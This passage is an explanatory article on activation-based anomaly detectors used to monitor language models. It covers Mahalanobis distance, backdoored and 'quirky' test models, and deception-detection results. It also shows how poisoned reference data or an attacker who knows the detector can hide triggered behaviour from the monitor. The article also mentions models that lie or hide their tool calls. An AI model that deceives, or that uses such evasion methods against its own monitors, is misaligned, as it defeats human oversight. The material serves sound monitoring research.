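# Can activation-based anomaly detectors survive contaminated and adversarial training data?

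## What is an activation-based anomaly detector, and how can its data be corrupted?

An activation-based anomaly detector monitors a neural network's internal numbers, called activations. It learns what they look like on ordinary inputs and flags any later input whose activations lie far from that pattern. AI safety researchers want such detectors to catch misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet, such as a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted during training, or a model acting honestly until dishonesty would benefit it. The statistical methods are old, and so is the main worry, which is that the detector's definition of "normal" comes entirely from data, some of which may be bad.

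### Activations and the monitors that read them

Each layer of a neural network takes in a vector (a list of numbers), transforms it with weights learned in training, and passes a new vector to the next layer. These intermediate vectors are the network's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one vector per token at every layer. In language models with seven or eight billion weights, each vector typically has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The detector uses the distances between these points.

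Cost is one reason to monitor activations instead of text. A developer can have a second language model read every exchange, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that a second model of comparable ability may double the computing bill, while the monitored model produces activations anyway when it runs. Activations also hold information that the output lacks. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for this kind of monitoring, cites earlier findings that simple classifiers on activations can identify whether a model "believes" a statement and can detect a planted behaviour.

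The activation monitors that AI companies describe are mostly probes, small classifiers that learn from labelled examples of good and bad. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled chunks of AI agents' work. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in their test, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that read the text. Labels can help a probe perform this well, but they also tie it to the kinds of harm that someone thought to collect examples of.

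An anomaly detector learns the patterns of normal behaviour and needs no examples of the attack or failure it is meant to catch. *TMT* (2026), a study of attacks on robot-control models, uses anomaly detectors for this reason. There is little alternative for some failures, such as an AI system turning on its operators, because no large set of labelled examples exists. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that anomalies are often rare or expensive to produce, as when producing one would mean wrecking an industrial machine, and that a collection of known anomalies seldom represents all the ways in which something can be abnormal.

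The drawback is that the detector measures unfamiliarity rather than harm, so it can raise false alarms and miss attacks. For example, a robot's activations will shift when it performs a legitimate task it has not seen before, while a hijacked robot that smoothly picks up the wrong object may never make an implausible movement.

### Flagging unusual reasons

Paul Christiano introduced the AI safety version of the idea in November 2022, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group he founded. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has computed internally but does not include in its output.

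Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. But a thief could swap in a fake between two frames of video, and the model could then predict the same picture for a different reason. The computation behind the prediction would differ, so Christiano proposes identifying the normal reason on cases without tampering, and then checking whether that reason still applies to each new case.

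Mechanistic anomaly detection is the general form of this approach. It flags outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process. This differs from flagging strange inputs, because a model may process a strange input in its usual way and an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way. Christiano hoped the method would extend to deception. A model might predict honestly throughout training because honest predictions keep it in service, then start to lie once deployed. Its honest and dishonest predictions would then come from different mechanisms, even though they involve the same parts of the network.

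There is no agreed definition of a "reason". Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* reduces the task to three things an experimenter can supply: a function, usually a neural network; trusted inputs, on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal; and untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. The untrusted inputs are unlabelled, since with labels the task would be ordinary classification. Activation-based detectors also need an assumption about how anomalies show up in the network. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) hypothesises that anomalous examples produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier. This is much weaker than what Christiano asked for, because an odd but harmless text can produce outlying activations, and a bad reason might leave them well inside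 the usual range.

To test the bet, researchers need models that misbehave under known conditions. Models that deceive of their own accord are hard to find, so researchers use models with backdoors instead. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes an image classifier that recognises aeroplanes normally but also answers "airplane" to any picture with a small checkerboard patch. In a language model, the trigger may be a phrase, a combination of phrases or a topic. Jenner acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because the backdoored model was explicitly trained to behave badly, whereas a scheming model would have had no practice before it first did so in earnest.

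### From a reference set to a score

An experiment by Johnston and colleagues illustrates the pipeline. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a fallible rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The name acts as the trigger. The detector has to flag when the model is using the rule of thumb, even though the detector's training data contains no Bob-like examples.

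The reference set consists of easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions are hard, and their names are all new to the detector. The test uses new names because an earlier version of the experiment had only one name for each character, so a detector could do well just by reacting to the word "Alice".

The experimenter first chooses a layer, with little theory to guide the choice. Kramár and colleagues use a middle layer for their probes. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that early layers of image classifiers often separated odd inputs from normal ones better than the last layer did. They scored inputs at every layer and took a weighted average of the scores.

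Next, the experimenter runs the n reference examples through the model and stores their activation vectors x₁, …, xₙ from that layer. Two summaries describe the cloud of points. The mean μ is its centre. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair of coordinates moves together:

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ  and  Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

(The Σᵢ with a subscript means "add up over all examples"; the bare Σ is the matrix.) A new input with activation vector x then receives as its score the Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936 for work on the comparison of skulls:

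d(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ shrinks differences in directions where the reference data varies a lot and magnifies them in directions where it hardly varies.

Two dimensions are enough to see this. Suppose a layer had only two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The reference points form a long, narrow ellipse along the diagonal. Now take two new inputs, A at (2, 2) and B at (2, −2). By ordinary distance both lie √8 ≈ 2.83 from the centre. For this covariance matrix the formula becomes

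d² = (x₁² − 1.6·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36

so that A gets d² = 1.6 / 0.36 ≈ 4.4 and B gets d² = 14.4 / 0.36 = 40. Their distances are 2.1 and 6.3. If the reference data follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, about 11% of normal inputs lie farther out than A, and about two in a billion lie farther out than B. Yet each of B's coordinates, on its own, is an unremarkable two standard deviations from the mean. Only the combination is odd: the first coordinate is high while the second is low, and in the reference data they rise and fall together.

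Whitening gives the same distances. It rescales the data to have a variance of 1 in every direction, after which Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance. The spread of the data is about 1.34 along the diagonal and 0.45 across it, and dividing 2.83 by each gives 2.1 and 6.3 again.

With 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix Σ has more than eight million distinct entries to estimate, and it has no inverse if the reference set contains fewer examples than coordinates. Johnston and colleagues had the same shortage of data with one of their other scores, so they first projected the activations onto the directions in which the trusted data varies.

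Lee and colleagues use a variant for classifiers that computes a separate mean for each class of image, shares one covariance matrix among the classes, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest mean. An image of an unusual dog should still be near the mean for dogs, so it gets a low anomaly score even if it is far from the average of dogs and lorries combined.

The last step is to choose a cutoff above which the detector raises an alarm. For Gaussian data, the cutoff can be calculated. In two dimensions, 1% of normal points have a distance above 3.03, so a cutoff there would pass A and flag B. Real activations are generally not Gaussian, so practitioners usually score additional normal inputs and set the cutoff so that only a chosen share of them exceeds it. Bad examples among those inputs can shift the cutoff even when the mean and covariance are accurate.

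### Other ways to estimate density

Using Mahalanobis distance amounts to fitting one Gaussian to the reference data and measuring how improbable a new point is under that Gaussian. A single Gaussian describes one ellipse-shaped cloud, but activations may form several clusters or lie along a curve. Some density-based detectors can model these shapes.

The *local outlier factor*, from 2000, measures how crowded the surroundings of a new point are, using the distances to its nearest reference points, and compares the result with the same estimate for those neighbours. A point in a much sparser spot than its neighbours gets a high score. Because the comparison is local, the method can handle a tight cluster and a loose cluster in the same dataset. It doesn't fit an overall shape that could summarise the data, so it has to keep the reference activations themselves.

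A *Gaussian mixture* describes the data as a weighted sum of several Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance. Engineers have used mixtures to represent the typical states of a machine, with one component per state. The user has to choose the number of components. If a component fits a cluster of bad reference points, the detector will treat that cluster as normal.

A *normalizing flow* is a neural network that learns an invertible map between the data and some simple distribution. Because the map is invertible, the change-of-variables rule gives the exact density at any point. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* calls flows a promising direction for anomaly detection but reports that they often assign high likelihood to anomalous inputs.

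An *autoencoder* compresses each vector into a smaller representation and then reconstructs the original from it. After training on the reference set, it should reconstruct normal vectors well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. The standard version doesn't estimate density, but it belongs here because a large error usually indicates a region where reference points are rare. Anomalies in the training data can corrupt the detector because the network may learn to reconstruct them too.

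### Judging a detector

The *false positive rate* is the share of normal inputs that a detector flags. Choosing a cutoff that lowers this rate also makes the detector miss more anomalies. The rate a developer can tolerate depends on the volume of traffic. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of benign conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers defences for Anthropic's Claude models, compares systems at a refusal rate of 0.1% on ordinary chats. With a million harmless requests a day, those rates would produce up to 50,000 and 1,000 daily false alarms, respectively.

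Researchers often prefer AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) because it does not depend on the cutoff. It is the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a low false positive rate. For example, if every anomaly scores higher than 90% of normal inputs and lower than the other 10%, the AUROC is 0.9, but the detector catches no anomalies at a false positive rate of 5%.

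The data available to the detector also matters. In *online* detection, it has only the trusted data and must judge each new input as it arrives. In *offline* detection, it also gets the pool of untrusted inputs, without labels, and can look for patterns across the pool. Johnston and colleagues compare the online setting to high-stakes use, where the first instance of bad behaviour has to be caught, and the offline setting to gradual improvement, where some failures are tolerable if they become rarer. In an earlier update on the same experiments, the research group EleutherAI suggests that offline detection might be easier if a model has only a few ways of going wrong, because the pool will then contain many examples of each. That advantage may disappear if every failure is of a new kind.

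### Three ways to corrupt the data

All of this assumes that the reference set is clean, that the monitored model does not produce misleading activations, and that nobody has designed an attack against the detector. Each assumption can fail while the others hold.

The data used to train an anomaly detector may already contain anomalies. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* gives the example of engineers who record a machine's "healthy" behaviour without noticing that it has begun to wear out. It describes the resulting data as a mixture, with a share 1 − ε from the normal distribution and a share ε, the contamination fraction, from the anomalous one. Language models have the same problem with user traffic. Kramár and colleagues include redacted user traffic in the data that a misuse monitor should not flag, and a density fitted to such traffic would also fit any attacks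 it contained. Contamination becomes poisoning when an adversary sends requests to raise ε. Bad points can distort the fit so that they pass as normal (masking) or so that good inputs look abnormal (swamping). A stricter cutoff may exclude some of the contamination, but it causes more false alarms. Developers can't simply insist on clean data because, according to the review, a fully and confidently labelled normal set is rare in practice.

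**The monitored model itself may be poisoned**, even if the reference set is clean. For example, an attacker adds images with a checkerboard patch (the trigger), all labelled "airplane", to an image classifier's training data. In Keenan and colleagues' set-up, the defender receives the trained weights and has a small set of trusted examples, but knows nothing about the training. Those examples still show how the model behaves without the trigger, so an input with the trigger may well stand out. Whether it does depends on how the backdoor affects the activations, which cleaning the reference set won't change.

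The two threats can occur together. Lee and colleagues compute their means and covariance from the classifier's own training examples, so if an attacker has tampered with those examples, the same images corrupt both the model and the detector's estimate of normal activations. The two problems still need different remedies, because a robust estimator can limit the damage to the means and covariance but leaves the backdoor in the model.

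**An attacker who knows the detector** can evade it without changing the reference set or the model. In the two-dimensional example, suppose an attack works whenever it moves the activations 2.83 units from the centre, in any direction. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector may land on B, which scores 6.3. One who knows the covariance matrix will choose A, which scores 2.1 and falls below the cutoff. Keenan and colleagues consider this a weakness of every method that looks for outliers among activations, because attackers can craft inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while producing activation patterns that look normal. An attacker who also controls training can shape the model so that its triggered activations resemble normal ones.

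Christiano proposed a game in which the defender commits to a detection algorithm before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. Winning reliably under those rules would be much stronger evidence than catching backdoors designed without knowledge of the detector. Tests can easily leave out an attacker who targets the detector. In its update, EleutherAI tried its detectors on images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier, which is an adversarial test of the classifier but doesn't show how well the detectors would withstand an attack.

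## How well do these detectors work when their reference data is clean?

With clean reference data, activation-based detectors usually beat chance, but they can be nearly perfect on one task and useless on another. When misbehaviour is rare, most of their alarms are false. Any damage from contaminated data adds to these weaknesses.

### Alice and Bob on ten tasks

Johnston and colleagues report results for ten question-answering tasks in their Alice-and-Bob experiment. Five are arithmetic, and the others cover city populations, which hemisphere a city is in, science (the SciQ dataset), whether a text is positive or negative, and whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral and Llama to follow a faulty rule when given a Bob-like name. They drew the reference questions from the easiest quarter and the test questions from the hardest.

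Mahalanobis distance reached a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The local outlier factor did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762. Quantum entropy, a score that also uses the unlabelled test questions, reached 0.936 and 0.791.

The means hide a sharp split between tasks. These are the Llama scores for Mahalanobis distance, combined across layers:

| Task | AUROC | Complication |
|---|---|---|
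| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring | 1.00 each | |
| Modular addition | 0.96 | |
| Sentiment | 0.54 | |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.53 | Llama had not learned Bob's rule |
| Hemisphere | 0.52 | Llama had not learned Bob's rule |
| Population | 0.49 | Correct answers flipped between reference and test |
| SciQ | 0.37 | Both of the above |

The detector's average of 0.741 covers all ten tasks, including three on which Llama had not learned to treat Bob differently, so there was no misbehaviour to find. Without those three, the average is 0.86. On Population, the correct answer was "true" for every easy Alice question and "false" for every hard one. That change is unrelated to Bob and may have obscured the difference between the characters, although detectors on Mistral worked despite the same flip. The clearest failure is Sentiment, where the detector scored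 close to chance even though Llama followed Bob's rule and the answers did not flip between easy and hard questions.

At least one success did not come from detecting misbehaviour. Detectors separated Alice from Bob well on modular addition (sums that wrap around, as on a clock), although Mistral never learned a separate rule for Bob on that task. Mahalanobis distance also did slightly better on questions where the two characters would give the same answer than on questions where they would differ (0.828 against 0.790 on Mistral). This could happen if the detector responds to unusual reasoning, since Bob's rule sometimes reaches the right answer for a bad reason, but it could also happen if the detector only reacts to names.

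Early results were optimistic partly because each character had only one name. EleutherAI had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 in that setting, using a detector built on probe outputs. Johnston and colleagues then compared the single-name and varied-name versions on Mistral, using Mahalanobis distance for both. Detection with varied names was at least as hard on every task except modular addition, and much harder on many. Sixteen names are still a very simple trigger, so this probably doesn't show how far performance would fall with a subtle one.

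### Why a second detector adds little

Some detectors tend to do poorly on the same tasks, so running them together may not cover the gaps. When Johnston and colleagues correlated detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers, Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with a score based on a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses each activation vector as a few active features out of many thousands, and the score counts the active features that never appeared in the reference set.

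Fitting an ellipse, measuring local crowding and counting new features are very different procedures, but they work and fail on the same tasks. The researchers conclude that most activation-based detectors make the same distinctions. However, the correlations are between success rates, not results on individual inputs, so two detectors could still miss different examples within a task.

Attribution features estimate how much the model's answer would change if some of its internal activity were replaced, for instance by its average value. Detectors using them provide a more independent signal, with a correlation of only 0.60 with Mahalanobis distance. When Mistral judged whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 on activations and 0.96 on attribution features. But simple ways of combining the two did not help in EleutherAI's earlier run on Mistral. Mahalanobis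 distance scored 0.871 on activations alone, 0.850 with attribution features appended, and 0.843 when the two sets of scores were averaged.

A more flexible density estimate did not help either. In a later update, EleutherAI passed Llama's activations through a normalizing flow. On each task, Mahalanobis distance performed almost exactly the same on the transformed activations as on the raw ones. The flow's own density, which came from the model before fine-tuning, generally gave poor scores.

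The limit seems to lie in the activations themselves. Both groups of results track a simple measure of how far apart the two characters are at a given layer:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ)

The numerator is the squared distance between the mean activations for Alice and for Bob, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the test activations. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that performed well when S was below 0.01, and few that performed badly when S was above 0.1. Computing S requires labelled Bob questions, which a developer lacks. The model's answers are a poor substitute, because EleutherAI found only a weak relation between separation in the activations and separation in the outputs (R² = 0.09). A model can therefore change its answers substantially while its average activations barely change. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

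The choice of layer adds to the uncertainty. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every layer because the location of a backdoor's signal varies between models. It places the signal in the middle layers of Llama 3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma 2.

### Mahalanobis++ and the length of a vector

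Mahalanobis distance has been tested for longer on image classifiers, where its performance also varies widely from model to model. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces much of this variation to the lengths of the activation vectors.

In the image classifier SwinV2-B, activation vectors varied in length far more than a Gaussian model predicts, both within classes and between them. If the activations for one class followed a Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, their squared length would stay close to tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖². Because the lengths varied so much, long vectors received high anomaly scores and short vectors received low ones, whether or not the image was odd. A plain black square activates the network weakly and produces a short vector, so it can pass as normal.

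The remedy is to divide every vector by its own length before fitting the detector and again before scoring:

x̂ = x / ‖x‖

Normalising turns both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8), so only direction matters. It also makes the spread of the classes more similar, which helps because the method fits one covariance matrix to all of them.

Müller and Hein tested 44 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the cutoff set to accept 95% of normal images. The plain method missed 42.5% of the odd images on average, and the normalised method missed 34.9%. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, a test set whose makers had removed stray normal images, normalising reduced the share missed from 58.2% to 31.3%. They also tried 17 kinds of synthetic image that should be easy to spot. On three example models, the plain method failed 5, 10 and 14 of these tests, while the normalised method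 failed none.

Three of the 44 classifiers did not benefit, but two of those already had vectors of fairly even length, which fits the explanation. The improvement is large for such a small change, but the detector still misses a third of odd images, which is a high rate. These experiments also don't establish that language models have the same problem. A good score on unfamiliar photographs doesn't carry over to images altered to fool a classifier. EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on altered images with an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance with a classifier built to resist such alterations.

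### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

The robot-control study *TMT* puts a backdoored model together with a clean reference set. Its researchers fitted detectors to trigger-free runs of three simulated tasks and tested them on seven other tasks, so a detector had to tell an attack from an unfamiliar but legitimate job. Their own detector, also called TMT, gave these results:

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Triggered runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
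|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | A white patch makes the robot fail its task | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | A "toxic box" in the scene becomes the robot's new target | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | A red dot and the word "carefully" make the gripper open | 73.6% | 0% |

TMT has two parts. The first learns what the vectors entering the network normally look like, which is similar to density estimation. The second learns to predict how a layer will change its input, and flags a run when the prediction is badly wrong. With reference runs from every task, the first part caught 95.4% of GoBA runs, but on unseen tasks it caught 0.57%. The second part's detection rate fell only from 88.8% to 83.4%, though the share of harmless runs it flagged rose from 0.2% to 7.4%. Evidently, the way the network transformed the vectors carried over to new tasks much better than the vectors' usual location did.

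TMT selects which layer to monitor by examining a suspicious run on a familiar task, after its own scores have confirmed that the run is an attack. The results on unseen tasks therefore assume that the attacker has already targeted a familiar task once.

A baseline called DUP-MS, which combines Mahalanobis distances with other statistics of the activations, did much worse. It caught no BadVLA runs and 4.9% of GoBA runs on unseen tasks. Its AUROC for BadVLA was 0.001, meaning it ranked nearly every triggered run as more normal than nearly every harmless one. With reference runs from all the tasks, it caught 99.2% of GoBA runs but also flagged 62.8% of harmless runs. The researchers also ran a small test on a real robot arm, with two tasks for fitting and two for testing. TMT and one of the simpler baselines made no errors, while DUP-MS caught every attack but flagged two thirds of the harmless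 runs.

### Harmful text

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a broad test on chat models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. For each of six language models, they fitted detectors to activations from about 206,000 safe examples, recorded at the last token of the model's own response. They then tested the detectors on hateful language, requests for harmful content, and prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training.

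On the five larger models, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.91, but with a cutoff that flagged 5% of safe inputs, it caught only 41% to 64% of the harmful ones. A probe trained on labelled harm caught 90% to 96%, though the comparison somewhat favors the probe because the test contained the kinds of harm it had been trained on. The researchers' own detectors, which group sparse-autoencoder features into clusters and compare each input with the nearest cluster, had average AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91, against 0.89 for plain Mahalanobis distance.

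Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested how much an anomaly detector helps a classifier catch kinds of harm that were in neither one's training data. They trained a guard model, a language model that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on data that left out seven kinds of failure. They fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's activations on safe conversations and added the Mahalanobis distance from it to the guard model's score. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the version built on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of the new failures without the detector and 44.8% with it. The biggest gain was on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), from 46.3% to 64.7%.

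The guard model arranged familiar safe and unsafe conversations along a line in its activations, and the detector helped most with failures that lay far from that line. The training data contained nothing like extreme flattery of the user, but the activations for such flattery lay close to the line, so the detector added little. The guard model had learned to keep the distinctions that its training rewarded, and such training can discard the differences that an anomaly detector needs.

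### Deception

There is much less evidence on deception. The quirky models don't test it, because Bob's answers come from a faulty rule and involve no intent to mislead. Three of Feng and colleagues' test sets are closer to deception. In the first, the assistant calls a tool that doesn't exist or reports success after an error, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised detection from 0.6% to 2.7%. In the second, the assistant hides its tool calls, and detection rose from 2.8% to 8.5%. In the third, the assistant's written reasoning shows that it suspects a test and plans long-term harm. Detection rose from 37.1% to 47.7%, but most of it came from the guard model. Labelled examples also shaped that model's activations, so even these modest gains aren't purely unsupervised.

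Some reports are far more favourable. *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) used Mahalanobis distance to detect deceptive behaviour in Llama models and reported perfect recall, meaning the detector caught every deceptive case. Recall is only informative alongside the false alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything also catches every case.

*Rift* (2026) uses a different measure of the model's internal states, called residual rank, which tends to be higher when a model lies. In three small chat models told to play a deceptive role, the lie scored above the honest answer on all 92 facts tested. Residual rank also separated lies from truth perfectly in a bluffing game where two of the models had to invent the false answer themselves. But each of the 92 comparisons paired an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, and a monitor in use has only one answer to examine. Without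 such pairs, residual rank did not distinguish deception from uncertainty in the smallest model tested.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for a supervised lie detector on Llama 3.1 8B, but researchers had instructed the model to deceive in all but 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but could barely do so for spontaneous lies. If labelled examples of lying don't solve this problem, good results for unsupervised detectors on role-played lies are weak evidence that they would catch a model deceiving for its own ends.

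### When anomalies are rare

AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are. The usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous, and that a detector catches 90% of anomalies and flags 1% of normal inputs, which is better than any of the language-model results above at that cutoff. In a million inputs there are 100 anomalies and 999,900 normal inputs. The detector raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

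90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More generally, if a share π of inputs is anomalous, and the detector flags a share r of anomalous inputs and a share f of normal ones, the share of alarms that are real is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). When π is 1 in 10,000, the false positive rate f matters far more than the detection rate r. Catching every anomaly would add ten true alarms per million inputs and leave the share of real alarms at about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 9 normal inputs in 100,000.

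Standard tests hide this because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) lists test sets in which attacks make up between 38.7% and 81.2% of the cases, and others with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases. On a balanced test, 99% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be real.

A detector can still be useful when few of its alarms are real. If each alarm only sends the input to a slower and more accurate check, the developer runs that check on 1% of traffic instead of all of it. Blocking a user or shutting down a model because of one alarm would be harder to justify. At the 8.5% detection rate for hidden tool calls, and with the same assumed rarity, only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real.

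### False alarms from harmless change

The calculation assumes that the false positive rate stays where the developer set it. A cutoff that flags 1% of the reference distribution will flag 1% of normal inputs only while those inputs keep coming from the same distribution. Normal inputs change without any misbehaviour as users take up new topics, write in other languages and find new uses for a model.

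Feng and colleagues tested this by machine-translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4% at a cutoff that should have flagged 1%. Chen and colleagues found that one of their own detectors also flagged unfamiliar harmless inputs. They set its cutoff to flag 5% of familiar safe inputs, then tested it on everyday sentence-completion problems and ordinary requests for help, neither of which were in the reference set. The detector flagged between 12% and 92% of these inputs, depending on the model. On three of the six models, the AUROC fell below 0.5 when the new harmless inputs were counted along with the familiar ones, so the detector would have done better with its ranking reversed.

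Mahalanobis distance is prone to this because it magnifies differences along directions in which the reference data hardly varies. If every reference conversation is in English, the activations may vary very little along whatever direction encodes language, so a harmless change of language produces a very large distance. Even a shift within one task can be visible. In EleutherAI's plots of the Population task, normal hard questions were visibly separate from the normal easy ones used as the reference.

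Developers can correct for a known shift with little extra data. Chen and colleagues used labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. This cut the false alarm rate on the new harmless inputs to at most 4.1%, because harmful and new harmless inputs mostly fell into different clusters. But the detector then needs some examples of harm, which removes part of its original appeal. Feng and colleagues needed only harmless examples. When they added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set, the false alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no loss in the average detection of real failures.

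Some invented numbers show how 20 examples can have such an effect. Suppose a reference set has 40,000 conversations and a variance of 1 along some direction, and Swahili text lies 200 units out in that direction. Its distance, measured in standard deviations, is then 200. Adding 20 Swahili examples, or 0.05% of the data, hardly moves the mean but adds about 0.0005 × 200² = 20 to the variance. The standard deviation rises from 1 to about 4.6, so the distance falls from 200 to about 44. For comparison, Feng and colleagues give 50 to 100 as the typical range of total distances in their detector. The formula doesn't depend on whether the added examples are harmless, so 20 attack examples in the same position would lower that attack's score by just as much.

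## How do bad reference points hide anomalies or incriminate normal inputs?

In the Swahili example, adding 20 conversations to the reference data cut the distance of similar ones from 200 to about 44. If the conversations had been attacks, this would have been masking, in which bad reference points make other bad points look normal. Bad reference points can also make good points look abnormal, which is called swamping.

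Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008) note in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* that, contrary to intuition, the most harmful outliers pull a fitted model so far towards themselves that it fits them well, which masks them. A lecture by Rousseeuw (2019), *Robust Statistics, Part 1*, gives an example with ten numbers, one of them far from the rest. That number lies 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, but it scores 31.0 when measured from the median in units based on the spread of the middle half of the data. In a sample of ten, no number can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so the common rule of flagging values beyond three standard deviations would never flag one.

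### Metal plates and Italian wines

Masking also occurs in real data with several measurements. Philips pressed thin metal plates into diaphragm parts for television sets. When a new production line started, engineers took nine measurements on each of 677 parts. Hubert and colleagues computed each part's Mahalanobis distance using the mean and covariance of all 677, then compared the distances with the usual cutoff of 4.36, which 2.5% of Gaussian data would exceed. The production run looked normal apart from a few isolated outliers.

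Robust distances use the same formula as the ordinary distances but take the mean and covariance from the most tightly concentrated part of the data. With robust distances, a block of about 75 consecutive parts, from number 491 to number 565, stood far from the rest. This block was 11% of the production run, and the ordinary distances had hidden it. The robust distances also changed noticeably after the first 100 parts. Philips engineers investigated both patterns and were able to interpret them.

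*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) shows how this happens with 59 Italian wines of one type. With only two measurements, malic acid and proline (an amino acid), ordinary distances showed three mild outliers, while robust distances clearly showed eight. The eight wines all lay towards one corner of the plot, and they had stretched the ordinary ellipse to include them. They had also tilted it, since the correlation between the two measurements was −0.37 with all the wines included and 0.10 in the robust fit. With all 13 measurements, ordinary distances flagged no wines and robust distances flagged seven.

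The hidden points need not be mistakes. In a sky survey of 132,402 objects, described in Hubert and colleagues' 2008 paper, ordinary distances on six measurements looked like those of a single Gaussian population. Robust distances revealed two groups, which astronomers identified as mainly stars and mainly galaxies. The galaxies were "outliers" only because there were fewer of them. A reference set of user traffic could contain a similar minority, and a developer could not tell from the statistics alone whether they were attackers or people writing in another language.

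### Why distance stops helping

The size of the effect follows from the formula for Mahalanobis distance. Suppose that a share 1 − ε of the reference set is clean, with mean 0 and covariance matrix C, and that the remaining share ε sits at a single point v. Let D be the distance of v under the clean fit, so that D² = vᵀC⁻¹v. The contaminated mean is εv, and the contaminated covariance is

Σ = (1 − ε)C + ε(1 − ε)vvᵀ

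The second term is extra variance along the line through v. Inverting this matrix with a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives the squared distance of v under the contaminated fit:

d² = (1 − ε)D² / (1 + εD²)

When D is small, the denominator is close to 1 and little changes. As D grows, the numerator and denominator grow in proportion, and d² levels off at

(1 − ε) / ε

Moving the bad points ten times farther from the mean also makes the standard deviation in that direction almost ten times larger. Their distance in standard deviations therefore barely changes, and its square can never exceed (1 − ε)/ε. In the Swahili example, ε was 0.05%, so the maximum distance was 44.7. The conversations were already close to that maximum at 200 units and would still have scored below 45 at 2,000 units.

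If this ceiling is lower than the detector's cutoff, the detector misses the bad points no matter how far away they are. For a cutoff c on the squared distance, this happens once ε exceeds 1/(1 + c). The cutoff usually comes from the chi-square distribution, which squared distances follow when the data is Gaussian. In nine dimensions, the 97.5% point is 19.0 (the square of the 4.36 in the Philips example), so about 5% contamination is enough to hide the bad points.

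Smaller shares cause partial masking. Solving the formula for D gives the greatest clean distance at which the bad points still pass the nine-dimensional cutoff:

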